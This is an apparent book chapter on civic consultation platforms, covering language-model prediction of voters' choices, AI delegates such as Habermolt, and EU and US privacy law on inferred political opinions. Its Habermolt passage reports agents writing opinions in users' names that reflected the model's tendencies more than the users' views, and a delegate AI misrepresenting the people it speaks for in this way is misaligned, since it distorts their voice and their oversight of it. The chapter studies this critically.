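The best-known test of Hidalgo's idea uses data from the 2022 Brazilian election site. Gudiño and colleagues took 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals, made by 267 participants. The 67 proposals form 2,211 possible pairs, and the average participant had judged about 33 of them, or 1.5 percent.

The researchers randomly split the participants into two halves. They used the choices of one half to fine-tune six language models, that is, to train existing models further. Each example described a Brazilian voter by sex, age group, education, political orientation and place of residence, then gave two proposals and the voter's choice. The researchers also included a copy of each example with the proposals in reverse order, because language models tend to favour an option for its position. They then used the models to predict the choices of the other half.

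LLaMA-2, a small model that Meta released in 2023, predicted 76.7 percent of these choices correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral and Falcon scored between 69 and 71 percent. BERT, an older kind of language model, did no better than guessing.

Gudiño and colleagues compared the models with a "bundle rule", which assumes that people on the left always choose proposals from Lula's programme and people on the right always choose Bolsonaro's. They sorted the choices by the participant's side and the source of the chosen proposal, and the models were more accurate than the rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. When left-wing participants chose one of Lula's proposals, the rule was right 71 percent of the time and every model was right at least 80 percent. The models also correctly predicted 65 to 77 percent of choices between two proposals from the same candidate, for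 which the rule makes no prediction.

The 76.7 percent is the accuracy of predictions about types of people, and does not show that the models can imitate a particular person. For each participant in the test half, the models were given demographic details and a stated political orientation, but none of that participant's earlier choices. Two young, left-wing women with degrees who live in Rio de Janeiro would get the same prediction for every pair, however much they disagreed. *One Person, One Bot* (2025), which argues for giving every citizen an AI delegate, accepts that the work stops far short of digital twins, meaning models that answer as one specific individual would.

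In some further tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo learned from some of a participant's own choices and predicted the rest. This improved the estimate of the group's overall ranking more than demographic details did, and the researchers suspect that the personal choices made the difference. However, they measured only the ranking, so the result does not show how often the model was right about an individual.

The experiment provides better evidence for enlarging a sample. Gudiño and colleagues ranked the proposals by win rate, the share of its comparisons that a proposal wins, and tested how closely a small sample could reproduce the win rates among all 267 participants. They measured this with R², the square of the correlation between the two sets of win rates, which is 100 percent when the correlation is perfect. A 5 percent sample, or about 13 people, reached an R² of about 30 percent. Adding predicted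 choices for about 51 others raised it to about 75 percent. For a 25 percent sample, the gain was only 7 to 10 percentage points, and the method was of little use for samples above about 30 percent. The experiment only tested how well the method reproduced the opinions of 267 volunteers, so it does not show that a language model can estimate Brazilian public opinion from the answers of 13 people.

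All six models predicted liberals more accurately than conservatives or centrists, and people with a college education more accurately than people without one. Liberals outnumbered conservatives among the participants, but the accuracy gap between them remained when the researchers trained the models on equal numbers from each side. Three of the models also predicted younger people better, while neither men nor women were consistently easier to predict. The models often changed their answer when the researchers swapped the order of the two proposals. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Falcon generally gave the same answer in more than 70 percent of cases, and the others, including LLaMA-2, were less consistent.

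### Newer models and personal twins

Plain popularity is a harder benchmark than the bundle rule. Most people may prefer clean energy to easier access to firearms, and software that has learned this will predict many choices correctly without any information about the person. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) applied a benchmark of this kind to four other datasets, including a survey on the 2016 US election. It predicted each person's answer to a question from the average of everyone else's answers. This method beat the language models on all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on a 100-point scale.

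They then subtracted the average from every answer and every prediction, to see how well the models predicted what was distinctive about each person. The models explained between 1.8 and 10.8 percent of this variation, with the highest figure for the election survey. No method could reach 100 percent, because people are partly inconsistent. In one dataset, about 2,000 Americans had answered the same questions twice, roughly four weeks apart. There, 61 percent of the variation was stable, and the model explained about 5 percent.

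More information about a person and newer models helped only a little. In another of the datasets, GPT-4.1 explained 0.1 percent of the variation without any description of the person, 2.2 percent with demographic details and 4.4 percent with a long record of earlier survey answers. None of the newer models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, exceeded 4.4 percent. Fine-tuning on human answers made the predictions vary as much as real people's answers do, but the predictions then tracked each person's actual answers less closely. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) likewise found that digital twins captured individuals only minimally better than models given an empty description.

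Prediction may work better for politics than for other subjects. On ten questions about participants' own support for policies, the model captured about a quarter of the stable differences specific to a person and a question, compared with less than 1 percent on 29 questions about other things. Long interviews may also improve predictions. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites a study by Park and colleagues in which twins that used interviews scored 0.83 on a large US social survey, compared with 0.74 for twins that used only demographic details. A score of 1 would mean that a twin matched people's answers as well as those people did when they repeated the survey. Ahn and colleagues object that such scores can be high even if a model predicts the same answer for everyone.

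Their most useful finding for a civic platform is that a much simpler method, a standard regression trained on other participants' answers to the same question, explained two to three times as much of the personal variation as the language model did. They acknowledge that the comparison is unequal, because the language model had no answers to that question. But Polis and Remesh do have other participants' answers. A language model is more useful for a new statement that nobody has voted on, or for people who have not taken part.

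A language model needs relevant written material to predict people's answers. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) used four models to reconstruct Czech voting from demographic profiles, and attributes their success partly to the thousands of articles that link age and education to party choice at every election. Few people have written about who supports a bypass around a particular town, so models would probably predict answers to a local consultation less accurately.

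### Letting software take part

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. At intervals the user sets, it looks through the open discussions and joins each one if it thinks its notes are sufficient. It then writes an opinion in the user's name and ranks the statements that agents have proposed as a common position. A voting rule picks the winner. The user need not be present, or even know the discussion exists, but can later correct anything the agent did.

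Opinions that agents wrote from their notes were more alike (average similarity 0.745, where 1 means identical) than opinions written after an interview on the topic (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions started with the same phrase. Longer notes did not make the opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions came from interviews on the topic, and variety is an imperfect sign of accuracy, but the pattern suggests that the opinions sometimes reflected the model's tendencies instead of the user's views.

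Only eight of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent on the site had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied or may never have checked. Correcting the notes affects only future discussions, so users have to find and fix each earlier mistake themselves, which takes longer the more the agent has done for them.

*One Person, One Bot* compares such an agent to a lawyer, who knows the subject and pursues the client's interests. A lawyer need not say exactly what the client would have said, so the standard is easier to meet in that respect, but failure is harder to detect. Researchers can check a predicted answer against the person's real one, but they have no similar test of whether an agent has understood someone's interests better than that person does. A client can at least question a lawyer's reasons, whereas Gudiño and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet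 has a good account of why a language model prefers one proposal to another.

### Objections and replies

The most basic objection to predicting votes is that it disenfranchises people. If software filled every gap for a typical Polis participant, it would supply about three quarters of that person's answers. Defenders can reply that a tally without predictions also disenfranchises people, because it gives those who can spare an hour more influence than those who can spare five minutes. That is a good argument for correcting the total, but not for attributing a particular opinion to a particular person. Some people leave a question blank because they have no view or do not want to give one. Lequeu and colleagues dropped neutral votes to make the platforms comparable, so the methods they tested had to fill every blank with support or opposition.

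Goldberg and colleagues worry that people may feel disenfranchised even if the predictions are good, and that predicted participation could weaken a consultation's legitimacy. They want platforms to disclose which votes are predicted. Platforms could do this simply by reporting separate totals for real and predicted votes. Gudiño-Rosero (2026) describes another risk of delegation in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, a doctoral thesis that continues the Brazilian work. Citizens who trust their agents may stop trying to understand what they are voting on, which the thesis calls political deskilling.

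A prediction also assumes that people will go on thinking as they did. Consultations often aim to change minds, as vTaiwan's 2024 workshop on AI did, and a model trained on people's first answers would miss the change. Revel and Pénigaud argue that many preferences take shape only when people face a decision, in which case there may be no existing answer to predict. Agents can ask people again, as Habermolt allows, but its users' habits suggest that many won't respond.

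If 200 randomly chosen people vote, the margin of error on a result near 50 percent is about 7 points. Adding 800 predicted votes makes the table look like a poll of 1,000, with a margin of 3 points, though only 200 people have voted. The predictions may reduce the real uncertainty somewhat, but they also add errors. Goldberg and colleagues list how to calculate a proper margin for such totals as an unsolved problem.

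Uneven accuracy would matter even if the average were excellent. If software predicts graduates' answers more accurately than other people's, filling in missing answers could reproduce the inequality it is meant to correct. Gudiño-Rosero concludes that one has to ask for whom a twin is accurate. Lequeu and colleagues give an example showing that equal accuracy is not enough either. One group supports a first proposal and opposes a second, while another group does the reverse. Software that predicts 50 percent support for both proposals in both groups is equally wrong about each group and hides their disagreement.

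Consent is hardest to obtain where prediction could be most useful. Someone who votes on a statement about late buses has not agreed to let software record a predicted view on petrol tax, and a person whom researchers add to a sample may not know about the consultation. Gudiño-Rosero proposes that citizens control the model, code and data behind their own twins, and that designers collect as little data as possible. The Brazilian results support collecting little data for estimates about a group, since adding location, sex and education to political orientation made little difference. A twin meant to answer for one individual needs much more. As an alternative, Gudiño-Rosero suggests modelling elected representatives from their public records, which would help citizens examine politicians' positions without a file on each citizen.

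### Using a prediction to ask a question

Many of these objections are weaker if the software uses predictions only to help decide what to ask. In the traffic consultation, it had enough evidence to predict Ben's view on petrol tax but not Farid's. It could show Farid the petrol tax statement next and add nothing to the tally until he votes. A wrong prediction would then waste one question, whereas a wrong prediction counted as a vote changes the result and may go unnoticed.

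The Habermas Machine, an experimental system from Google DeepMind, combines prediction with real votes. Revel and Pénigaud describe how participants write down their opinions and a language model drafts possible group statements. Other models, trained on rankings the participants gave earlier, predict how each person would rank the drafts. The system uses these predictions to select four drafts, so participants don't have to read them all. The participants rank those four to choose a winner, then comment on it, and the process starts again.

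Revel and Pénigaud would limit prediction to roles of this kind. They compare its results to a compass, which helps a group find its way without prescribing a route, and they reject using the results for binding decisions. Advocates of prediction are also cautious. Gudiño and colleagues wrote in 2024 that language models were not ready for full augmented democracy, and Gudiño-Rosero's thesis does not recommend handing political decisions to autonomous AI. Lequeu and colleagues say that prediction can only complement a consultation that already reaches a broad public.

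Choosing the questions is still a form of power. If the Habermas Machine wrongly predicts that people will dislike a draft, they never get to rank it, so nobody discovers the error. Organisers could guard against this by including a few drafts at random, which would also let them keep checking the software's accuracy.

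## The case for treating a set of answers as a protected political profile

Grouping participants and predicting their answers both require a record of each person's political opinions. Data-protection authorities and many privacy scholars worry about that record even when the people who compile it mean well, because someone else may obtain it later or its owners may find a new use for it. Their argument starts from the secret ballot.

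People vote in private because anyone who knows how they voted can punish them or pay them for it. Until 1958, Chile's parties printed their own ballot papers, so a landlord could see which one a farm worker carried to the polls. Jean-Marie Baland and James Robinson found in *Land and Power* (2008) that right-wing parties, which landowners favoured, did much better in places where many people worked as tenants on large estates. That difference disappeared once the state introduced a single official ballot paper.

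France adopted the polling booth in 1913, and it mattered most in villages, where everybody knew everybody. The CNIL's *Civic tech, data and Demos* (2019) calls for the same protection online, so that people can express themselves on a civic platform without social pressure or fear of repercussions in their everyday lives. The CNIL is the French data-protection authority, but this foresight report does not necessarily give its official position.

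A civic platform also records far more than a ballot paper, which holds one choice and no name. Smartvote and Polis often collect dozens of answers from one person. An employer would learn more from someone's views on strikes, immigration and dismissal law than from finding out that they vote for the Greens.

### Being heard and being classified

Participants who agree to have their views counted have not necessarily agreed to be sorted into opinion groups. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that privacy depends on whether information moves in ways that suit the setting in which a person gave it. Patients tell doctors things they would not want an employer to hear, and nobody thinks they have given up their privacy by doing so. In the traffic consultation, Ben expects the council to count his vote against the bypass, but he doesn't expect a file that places him among the opponents of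 cars.

Asking Ben's permission would not fully solve the problem. Solon Barocas and Nissenbaum point out that a few volunteers can reveal a great deal about people who resemble them. Anyone could apply a model like those in the Brazilian experiment to people who had never visited the site and so never had a chance to refuse.

The CNIL's report gives examples of personal data being reused for political purposes. In 2004, the Venezuelan government published the names of people who had signed a petition for a referendum to remove President Hugo Chávez. Others used the list to discriminate against the signatories at work and in public administration, even though Chávez soon asked for this to stop. In France, the head of a regional government took the phone numbers of secondary-school students from a database and texted them good wishes for the new school year. The texts led to complaints, and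 the CNIL reminded the politician of the rules. An organiser may not use a file from a consultation for political campaigning unless the participants consent.

In a 2019 survey of 2,112 French internet users, 51 percent had taken part in an online consultation, and 87 percent of those participants had used their real identity. The CNIL report recommends that platforms check who people are but let them appear under a pseudonym. It also recommends keeping contributions that would link a person to an opinion out of search engines, and deleting or anonymising the data after a fixed period. Decidim, the open-source platform that Barcelona first funded, offers one such protection by letting organisers write to participants through the platform without seeing their e-mail addresses.

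The report acknowledges that collecting less data can make manipulation harder to expose. France's Great Debate of 2019, a national consultation that followed the Yellow Vest protests, asked participants only for a postcode. The researcher Clément Mabi objected that organised interest groups could manipulate it and no one would be able to expose them. The case for knowing who took part is stronger when a platform's results have more influence.

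The Council of Europe's *Guidelines on data protection in and for political campaigns* (2022) define what deserves protection more broadly. The Council is a human-rights organisation with more members than the EU, and its guidelines interpret Convention 108+, the modernised version of its data-protection treaty. They count party membership, "an opinion about a policy preference" and "a predicted or inferred score on political beliefs or attachments" as political opinions. Under that definition, a single answer about parking charges or a person's coordinates on an opinion map could qualify.

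The guidelines warn that such data can lead to voter suppression and intimidation, and that knowledge of who supported the governing party can affect who receives public services. Campaigns should therefore show people, on request, any score that measures their ideology, and explain the reasoning behind it. They should not use data on voters' opinions to choose government appointees or to reward supporters. The guidelines address parties and referendum campaigns, so they do not directly bind a neutral questionnaire or a town council. But the danger they describe comes from the record, so a council's record of the same answers is no less dangerous.

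### What the GDPR requires

The main EU law on the subject is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It covers personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identified or identifiable living person. An e-mail address, an account number or a cookie can make someone identifiable even if nobody has recorded their name.

If residents log in to the town's website and its software places each of them in an opinion group, they are being profiled. Article 4 of the GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their preferences, interests or behaviour. The GDPR has no general ban on profiling, but the council must tell residents about it, and residents have rights to see, correct and sometimes erase the result.

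Article 9 contains the stricter rule. Unless an exception applies, it prohibits processing personal data that reveal political opinions, religious beliefs, trade union membership, health, sexual orientation and a few other matters. Lawyers call these special categories of data. Processing includes collecting and storing, so the prohibition applies even before anybody uses or publishes the data.

Explicit consent is the exception that matters most for civic platforms. *Putting the Fox in Charge?* (McDonagh and Donnelly, 2020), a study of how the GDPR applies to political parties, sets out what makes consent valid. People must have a real choice and must know who will process which of their data, and for what purpose. They must be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it. McDonagh and Donnelly doubt that parties will often meet these conditions, partly because a party may not know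 at the start how it will later use the data it collects.

A Polis organiser who publishes the votes has a similar difficulty with consent. The organiser can explain the opinion groups, which participants see on the screen, and ask for consent to them, but cannot explain what strangers will do with a published file. A participant who later changes their mind cannot recall the copies. Consent to grouping also does not cover predicting someone's answers on other subjects, which would be a separate purpose.

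A second exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". Someone who argues for the bypass under their own name in the local paper has probably done this, but someone who clicks "agree" on a consultation page has not, even if the organiser later publishes the votes, because the organiser made that decision. The exception lifts only the Article 9 prohibition. People who use public data must still have a lawful ground and a stated purpose, and must be open about what they do, as the law firm Fox Rothschild notes in its summary of a 2019 statement by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities.

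Other exceptions are narrower. A political movement may process the opinions of its members and regular contacts, provided it does not pass them on without consent. This could help a movement like Aufstehen when it consults its supporters. A public authority may rely on a law that serves a substantial public interest and includes safeguards. That may suit a town council better than consent, since residents may feel unable to refuse an authority they depend on. Researchers may use special-category data for science or statistics if EU or national law allows it.

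Article 6 requires a legal basis, such as consent or a public task, for any use of personal data, even when an exception to Article 9 applies. McDonagh and Donnelly reported in 2020 that regulators decided case by case whether both articles applied. In December 2023, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, held that both articles applied in a case about medical data, and its reasoning suggests the same for political opinions. The organiser may also have to assess the risks before starting. According to the CNIL's report, such an assessment is compulsory for civic platforms because they collect sensitive data on a large scale.

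### Opinions that nobody stated

Agreeing with "Reduce immigration" directly reveals a political opinion, while agreeing with "Run buses until midnight" may reveal very little. The harder legal question is how to treat facts that appear only when the data is combined or analysed, as it is in all opinion-mapping software.

The Court of Justice interpreted Article 9 broadly in August 2022, in OT (C-184/20). A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required the head of a publicly funded environmental organisation to declare private interests, and the authorities published such declarations online with the name of the person's spouse or partner. Readers can usually deduce a person's sexual orientation from their partner's name, and the Court held that this was enough to bring the publication under Article 9, even though the name is not in itself information about sexual orientation.

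Meta v Bundeskartellamt (C-252/21), from July 2023, extended this reasoning to online tracking. Germany's competition authority had objected to Facebook linking its users' accounts to their visits to other websites, including those of political parties and sites about health or gay dating. The Court held that linking such visits to an account could fall under Article 9 if it allowed sensitive information to be revealed, whether or not the information was correct and whether or not the company was seeking it.

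The Court also ruled that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, the prohibition applies to the whole set if it contains even one sensitive item. An answer matrix is usually such a set. An answer about late buses may be politically harmless, but a row that also contains a vote on immigration gets the stricter protection. The Court also held that visiting a website does not make a person's interest in its subject public. Clicking a "like" or "share" button does so only if the user has knowingly chosen settings that show the click to an unlimited number of people.

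Schrems v Meta (C-446/21), decided in October 2024, concerned what a company may do after a person has spoken openly about a sensitive fact. The Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems had mentioned being gay at a public panel discussion. The Court accepted that this might have made the fact manifestly public, but held that it did not entitle Meta to gather other data on his sexual orientation from outside its platform and analyse them for advertising. Schrems had also received an advertisement for an Austrian politician because Meta's analysis found similarities between him and other users who had "liked" that politician, a grouping that closely resembles an opinion group.

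On the same day, the Court decided in Lindenapotheke (C-21/23) that online orders for non-prescription medicines are health data, even when it is only probable that the buyer will take them. Together, these judgments strongly suggest that a political position computed for an identifiable person falls under Article 9, even if the position is uncertain. Critics reply that the rule has no obvious limit. A postcode, a surname or a newspaper subscription can be weak evidence of how someone votes, and if all such evidence counted, nearly all data would be sensitive. The Court has not yet said how weak the evidence must be to fall outside the rule, and none of these cases involved a civic platform.

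### The Austrian Post case

The closest real case involves Austria's postal service, Österreichische Post, which also sells addresses to advertisers. From 2017 it used an algorithm to estimate Austrians' party affinities so that parties could decide whom to send their leaflets. The algorithm used social and demographic characteristics, and the company had not asked the people concerned any political questions. In January 2019, the investigative site Addendum reported that the company held such estimates for about 2.2 million people.

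The company's method was similar to predicting Ben's view on petrol tax, but it used characteristics such as age and place of residence instead of earlier answers. The company defined groups of people likely to be interested in a party's advertising, then assigned individuals to them. It argued that the result described a marketing group and was not information about any particular person. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court rejected that argument in 2021. It held that once the company had attached an estimated affinity to a named individual, the estimate was personal data about that person's political opinions, however uncertain it was.

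One man sued after the algorithm assigned him a high affinity for a party. He had not consented to the processing and felt insulted and exposed, although the company had not shared the estimate with anyone. The courts in Vienna ordered the company to stop processing the data but rejected his claim for €1,000 in compensation. The Austrian Supreme Court then asked the Court of Justice when someone in his position is entitled to compensation.

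In May 2023, the Court of Justice answered in UI v Österreichische Post (C-300/21) that a breach of the GDPR does not by itself entitle anyone to compensation. A claimant has to prove some damage and show that the breach caused it. But the damage need not be financial, and national courts may not dismiss a claim because the distress falls below some threshold of seriousness. The Court ruled only on compensation and did not itself decide whether a party affinity falls under Article 9.

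The case makes it hard to argue that a position inferred by a civic platform is only a statistic once it is linked to a named person. But it also suggests that enforcement through private claims will be weak, because people who never learn they were labelled cannot sue, and those who find out may win very little.

### Political advertising and the AI Act

Regulation 2024/900, most of which has applied since October 2025, restricts the use of such data in political advertising. An advertiser may use personal data to target political advertisements online only if it collected the data directly from the person and they gave explicit consent specifically for political advertising. Even with that consent, it may not use special-category data to profile people. A person's consent can therefore make it lawful to store their political answers, but not to use those answers to target them with online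 political advertisements.

Suppose a party runs its own quiz before an election and uses people's political answers to sort them into opinion groups. It could not then use those groups to show one social media message to people who worry about rents and another to people who worry about crime, but it could publish both messages for everyone. The regulation exempts some communications, such as a party's newsletters to its own members, and the GDPR still governs data that canvassers use on the doorstep.

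A questionnaire might itself be political advertising. The definition covers most messages from parties and candidates, and messages from others that are designed and likely to influence a vote. A party's own quiz would probably qualify, but Wahl-O-Mat probably would not, because a public agency runs it and it treats parties equally.

Annex III of the EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election or referendum" or people's voting behaviour. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document how the system works and allow for human oversight, among other duties.

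A voting advice application can belong on this list only if it is an AI system. The Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs and excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Wahl-O-Mat uses a fixed formula to compare a user's answers with each party's, so it is probably not covered. A platform that learns political dimensions from data, predicts missing answers or advises users through a language model is much more likely to be covered.

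The next difficulty is the word "intended". Operators of voting advice applications generally aim to inform voters, and they can argue that informing differs from influencing. A critic can answer that a ranked list of parties has little purpose unless it might affect how someone votes. The Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task, but the exemption doesn't cover any system that profiles people. A learning system that estimates each user's political position would therefore have difficulty qualifying. The high-risk rules probably don't cover simple matching tools but may cover AI advisers, though no court has decided the point.

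The AI Act's duties for systems listed in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027.

### Changes under negotiation

The European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. A draft leaked shortly before would have limited Article 9 to data that directly reveal a sensitive fact, so many inferred opinions would have lost its protection. The Commission dropped that change before publishing the proposal.

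The Digital Omnibus, as first proposed, would narrow the definition of personal data so that information about a person would not count as personal for an organisation that cannot identify them. According to the IAPP (2026), an association of privacy professionals, a draft that the member states discussed in February removed this change. The digital-rights network EDRi welcomed the removal in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, settled its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and kept the existing definition, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

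Part of the idea has survived in another form. KIberblick describes a new Article 25a on pseudonymised data, meaning data in which a code replaces the name and someone else holds the key. Such data would not be personal for a third party who cannot identify the people behind the codes, but would become personal again if that party passed them to someone who can. The GDPR could therefore not apply to a researcher who downloads coded votes from a consultation, although it would still apply to the organiser who holds the key.

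The Council also wants to let companies develop and run AI without consent, on the basis of a "legitimate interest". The campaign group noyb, which Schrems founded, calls this "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026) and argues that companies' interests would automatically prevail over people's rights. KIberblick's interpretation is less drastic, since a company would still have to weigh its interest against those of the people affected. In either interpretation, legitimate interest would replace consent only as the legal basis under Article 6. For special categories of data, the Council proposes a narrower exception that covers sensitive data left in a training set by accident. A company that finds such data would have to delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of the system's outputs and away from third parties.

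This exception would not cover a platform that wants to train a model on its participants' political answers, because the platform collected those answers on purpose. The Council's position, as these accounts describe it, also does not remove inferred political opinions from Article 9. This could still change, since the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027 and the two institutions must then agree on a text.

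### The American contrast

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, and many states let campaigns or the public see which party a voter has registered with. California's privacy law counts an inference in a consumer's profile as personal information, but it lists religious beliefs and union membership as sensitive information and not political opinions. The law also applies mainly to larger businesses, so it does not cover most nonprofit and government consultations.

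American law protects political privacy chiefly against the state. In NAACP v. Alabama (1958), the Supreme Court refused to let Alabama obtain the membership list of a civil-rights organisation whose members had faced dismissal and violence. But in Doe v. Reed (2010), it held that a state may generally disclose the names of people who sign referendum petitions, unless the signers can show they are likely to face threats or reprisals. Justice Scalia wrote that democracy needs citizens with the courage to stand up in public for their political acts. European law starts from the opposite presumption, protecting political opinions even when no one has made a threat.

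### The platform builders' reply

Builders of civic platforms can answer that a consultation is closer to a public meeting than to an election. The CNIL's report recognises many degrees of visibility between the secret ballot and the speaker's podium, and notes that readers may understand an argument better if they know where its author comes from. Bribery is also less of a threat when the result is not binding, because few people would pay for votes in a discussion that a ministry is free to ignore. A platform that distributes public money is a more tempting target.

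Data protection is a poor defence against bribery. A secret ballot works partly because voters leave the booth without proof of how they voted, so a buyer cannot check that they voted as agreed. The GDPR gives people the right to a copy of their data, which they could show to a buyer as proof. The comparison with the ballot therefore helps explain why outsiders should not see people's answers, but it is less useful for working out how to stop participants from selling them.

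The builders' main legal reply is that the GDPR does not cover anonymous participation. This is correct if the participation really is anonymous, but a participant who has given no name may still be identifiable. Wahl-O-Mat comes close to anonymity by not storing answers. Platforms that group people, however, must keep their votes for at least as long as the grouping takes, and most want to recognise a returning visitor.

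In September 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on whether comments from a different kind of consultation were personal data. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had invited shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular to comment on whether it owed them compensation. Participants proved their identity when they registered. The agency then replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the key. The court held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who expresses it, but that whether that person is identifiable depends on who holds the data. The comments were therefore personal data for the agency, but might not be for Deloitte. The agency still had to tell participants about Deloitte when it collected their comments, because that duty depends on whether the collector can identify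 them.

The same test applies to an opinion group. Suppose the town's server stores "group 2" beside Eva's e-mail address. The label relates to Eva, who is identifiable, and it summarises her opinions, so it is personal data and very probably special-category data. The same is probably true if the server stores a cookie instead of an address, since the council can still recognise Eva's browser and use the label to decide what to show her. If the council publishes a file in which row 5 belongs to group 2, the label is personal data for a reader only if that reader has a realistic way to find out that row 5 is Eva. A draft recital in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) restates the Court's standard that identification is not reasonably likely if the law prohibits it or if it would take disproportionate time, money and labour. How often readers could identify people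 from such files is an empirical question. A report that group 2 contains half the residents is not personal data, unless the town is so small that everyone can guess who they are.

An anonymous label can also become personal later. If the council trains a model on the published rows, the model can put another resident in group 2 when that resident logs in and answers three questions, even if it contains nothing about Eva. The label then belongs to an identifiable person. Removing names from the original data set protects the people in it, but not the people the model later labels. The central issue in the Austrian Post case was the same step from describing a group to recording a label beside someone's name.

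Builders also argue that strict rules favour large firms over civic groups. A risk assessment or legal opinion costs a volunteer organisation about as much as it costs a corporation, which can spread the expense over millions of users. Some evidence for this comes from another market. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) that websites used about 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers shortly after the GDPR took effect, and that the market became about 17 percent more concentrated, largely to Google's benefit. The rules on political advertising had a similar side effect, as Meta and Google stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU. Meta's ban includes social issues, so an organiser there might now be unable to recruit participants through Facebook the way vTaiwan did in 2015.

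Looser rules can favour large firms too. noyb argues that the Council's plans for AI would mainly benefit companies that already hold enormous amounts of personal data, since most European firms have neither the data nor the capital to compete. Small organisers can also avoid much of the burden by collecting less. The CNIL offers free software for risk assessments and suggests in its report that the makers of civic platforms agree on a common code of conduct, so that each town or association need not work out the law alone.

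## How accurately a few answers or comments reveal a person's politics

It takes fairly few answers to well-chosen political questions to reveal the general direction of a person's politics, but many more to predict their views on particular issues or to find the candidates who suit them best. European law protects an inferred political opinion even if it is wrong, but accuracy matters for almost every other purpose. A voter who stops after ten questions may want to know whether the rest would change the recommended candidates, and a council that uses software to sort residents' comments into left and right needs to know how far to trust the result.

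### From legislators' votes to voters' answers

Most methods for placing people on a political scale come from the study of parliaments. In 1985, the American political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal published a spatial model of legislators' votes. A spatial model gives each person a position in a space of one or more dimensions and predicts their answers from that position. A parliament's voting record is an answer matrix, with a row for each legislator and a column for each vote. Poole and Rosenthal's method, NOMINATE, also gives each vote a "yes" position and a "no" position in the space, and assumes that legislators usually choose the nearer one. The software adjusts all these positions to fit the record as well as possible, and doesn't need labels showing which legislators are on the left.

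In *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*, Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004) proposed a Bayesian alternative that works for a legislature of any size, however few votes are on record. A Bayesian method starts with a probability for every possible position and revises these probabilities with each vote, so the result also shows how uncertain each estimated position is. Clinton and Jackman (2009) argue that classical statistics does not suit voting records because it relies on the idea of repeated random sampling from a population, which is impossible with a parliament's votes.

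The formula behind these newer models comes from psychometrics, the measurement of abilities and other mental traits, as *Practical issues in implementing and understanding Bayesian ideal point estimation* explains. In a school test, the chance of a correct answer depends on the pupil's ability and the difficulty of the question. In politics, a position takes the place of ability. For Smartvote's questions, Bachmann and colleagues use this version:

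P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βx + α))

Here x is the person's position, β is the question's slope, α is its offset and e is a constant, about 2.718. A steep slope means people at opposite ends of the scale nearly always give different answers. A slope of zero means the answer is unrelated to position, as with views on late buses in the traffic consultation. The offset raises or lowers everyone's chance of answering "yes", so a popular proposal has a high offset.

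Suppose there are three possible positions, left (−1), centre (0) and right (1), all equally likely at first. Someone answers three questions, each with a slope of 2 and no offset. For each question, the formula gives a 12 percent chance of a "yes" from a person on the left, 50 percent from one in the centre and 88 percent from one on the right. After each "yes", the software multiplies the probability of each position by the chance of a "yes" there, then rescales the results so they add up to 100 percent.

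| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any answer | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After one "yes" | 8% | 33% | 59% |
| After two | 1% | 24% | 75% |
| After three | 0.2% | 15% | 84% |

A single contrary answer can change this estimate substantially. If the third answer is "no", the centre becomes the most likely position, at 54 percent, and the right falls to 40 percent.

The most revealing answers are often those that go against the majority. If a question about a popular proposal has the same slope but an offset of 3, even 73 percent of people on the left say "yes", so a "yes" raises the probability that someone is on the right only from 33 to 37 percent. But a "no" raises the probability that they are on the left to 83 percent, about as much as three answers do in the first example.

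The calculation assumes that a person's answers are connected only through their position. Two versions of the same question would therefore count as separate evidence, and the estimate would look more certain than it is. The software also has to estimate each slope and offset from other people's answers, which is difficult if only a few dozen have responded.

Early spatial models used a single dimension because it reflected American politics and predicted votes well enough, and because calculating more dimensions was too complex (Bachmann, van der Weijden and colleagues, 2025, *Adaptive political surveys and GPT-4*). Researchers have since added dimensions and applied such models to other parliaments, Twitter posts and voter surveys.

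### Choosing the next question

Smartvote offers a short form for voters in a hurry. For the 2019 elections, its researchers picked 31 of the 75 questions by hand. Bachmann, Sarasua and Bernstein (2024), in *Fast and Adaptive Questionnaires for Voting Advice Applications*, tested how closely the short form's recommendations match those of the full questionnaire. They took 1,912 candidates from the seven major parties who had answered all 75 questions, and used 290 of them as stand-ins for voters. They revealed the stand-ins' answers one at a time and compared the 32 candidates recommended after each answer with the 32 recommended after the full set.

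Only about 13 of the 32 names recommended from the short form's 31 answers, or 40 percent, also appeared in the final list. A random choice would have matched about 2 percent, so the short form still narrows the field considerably.

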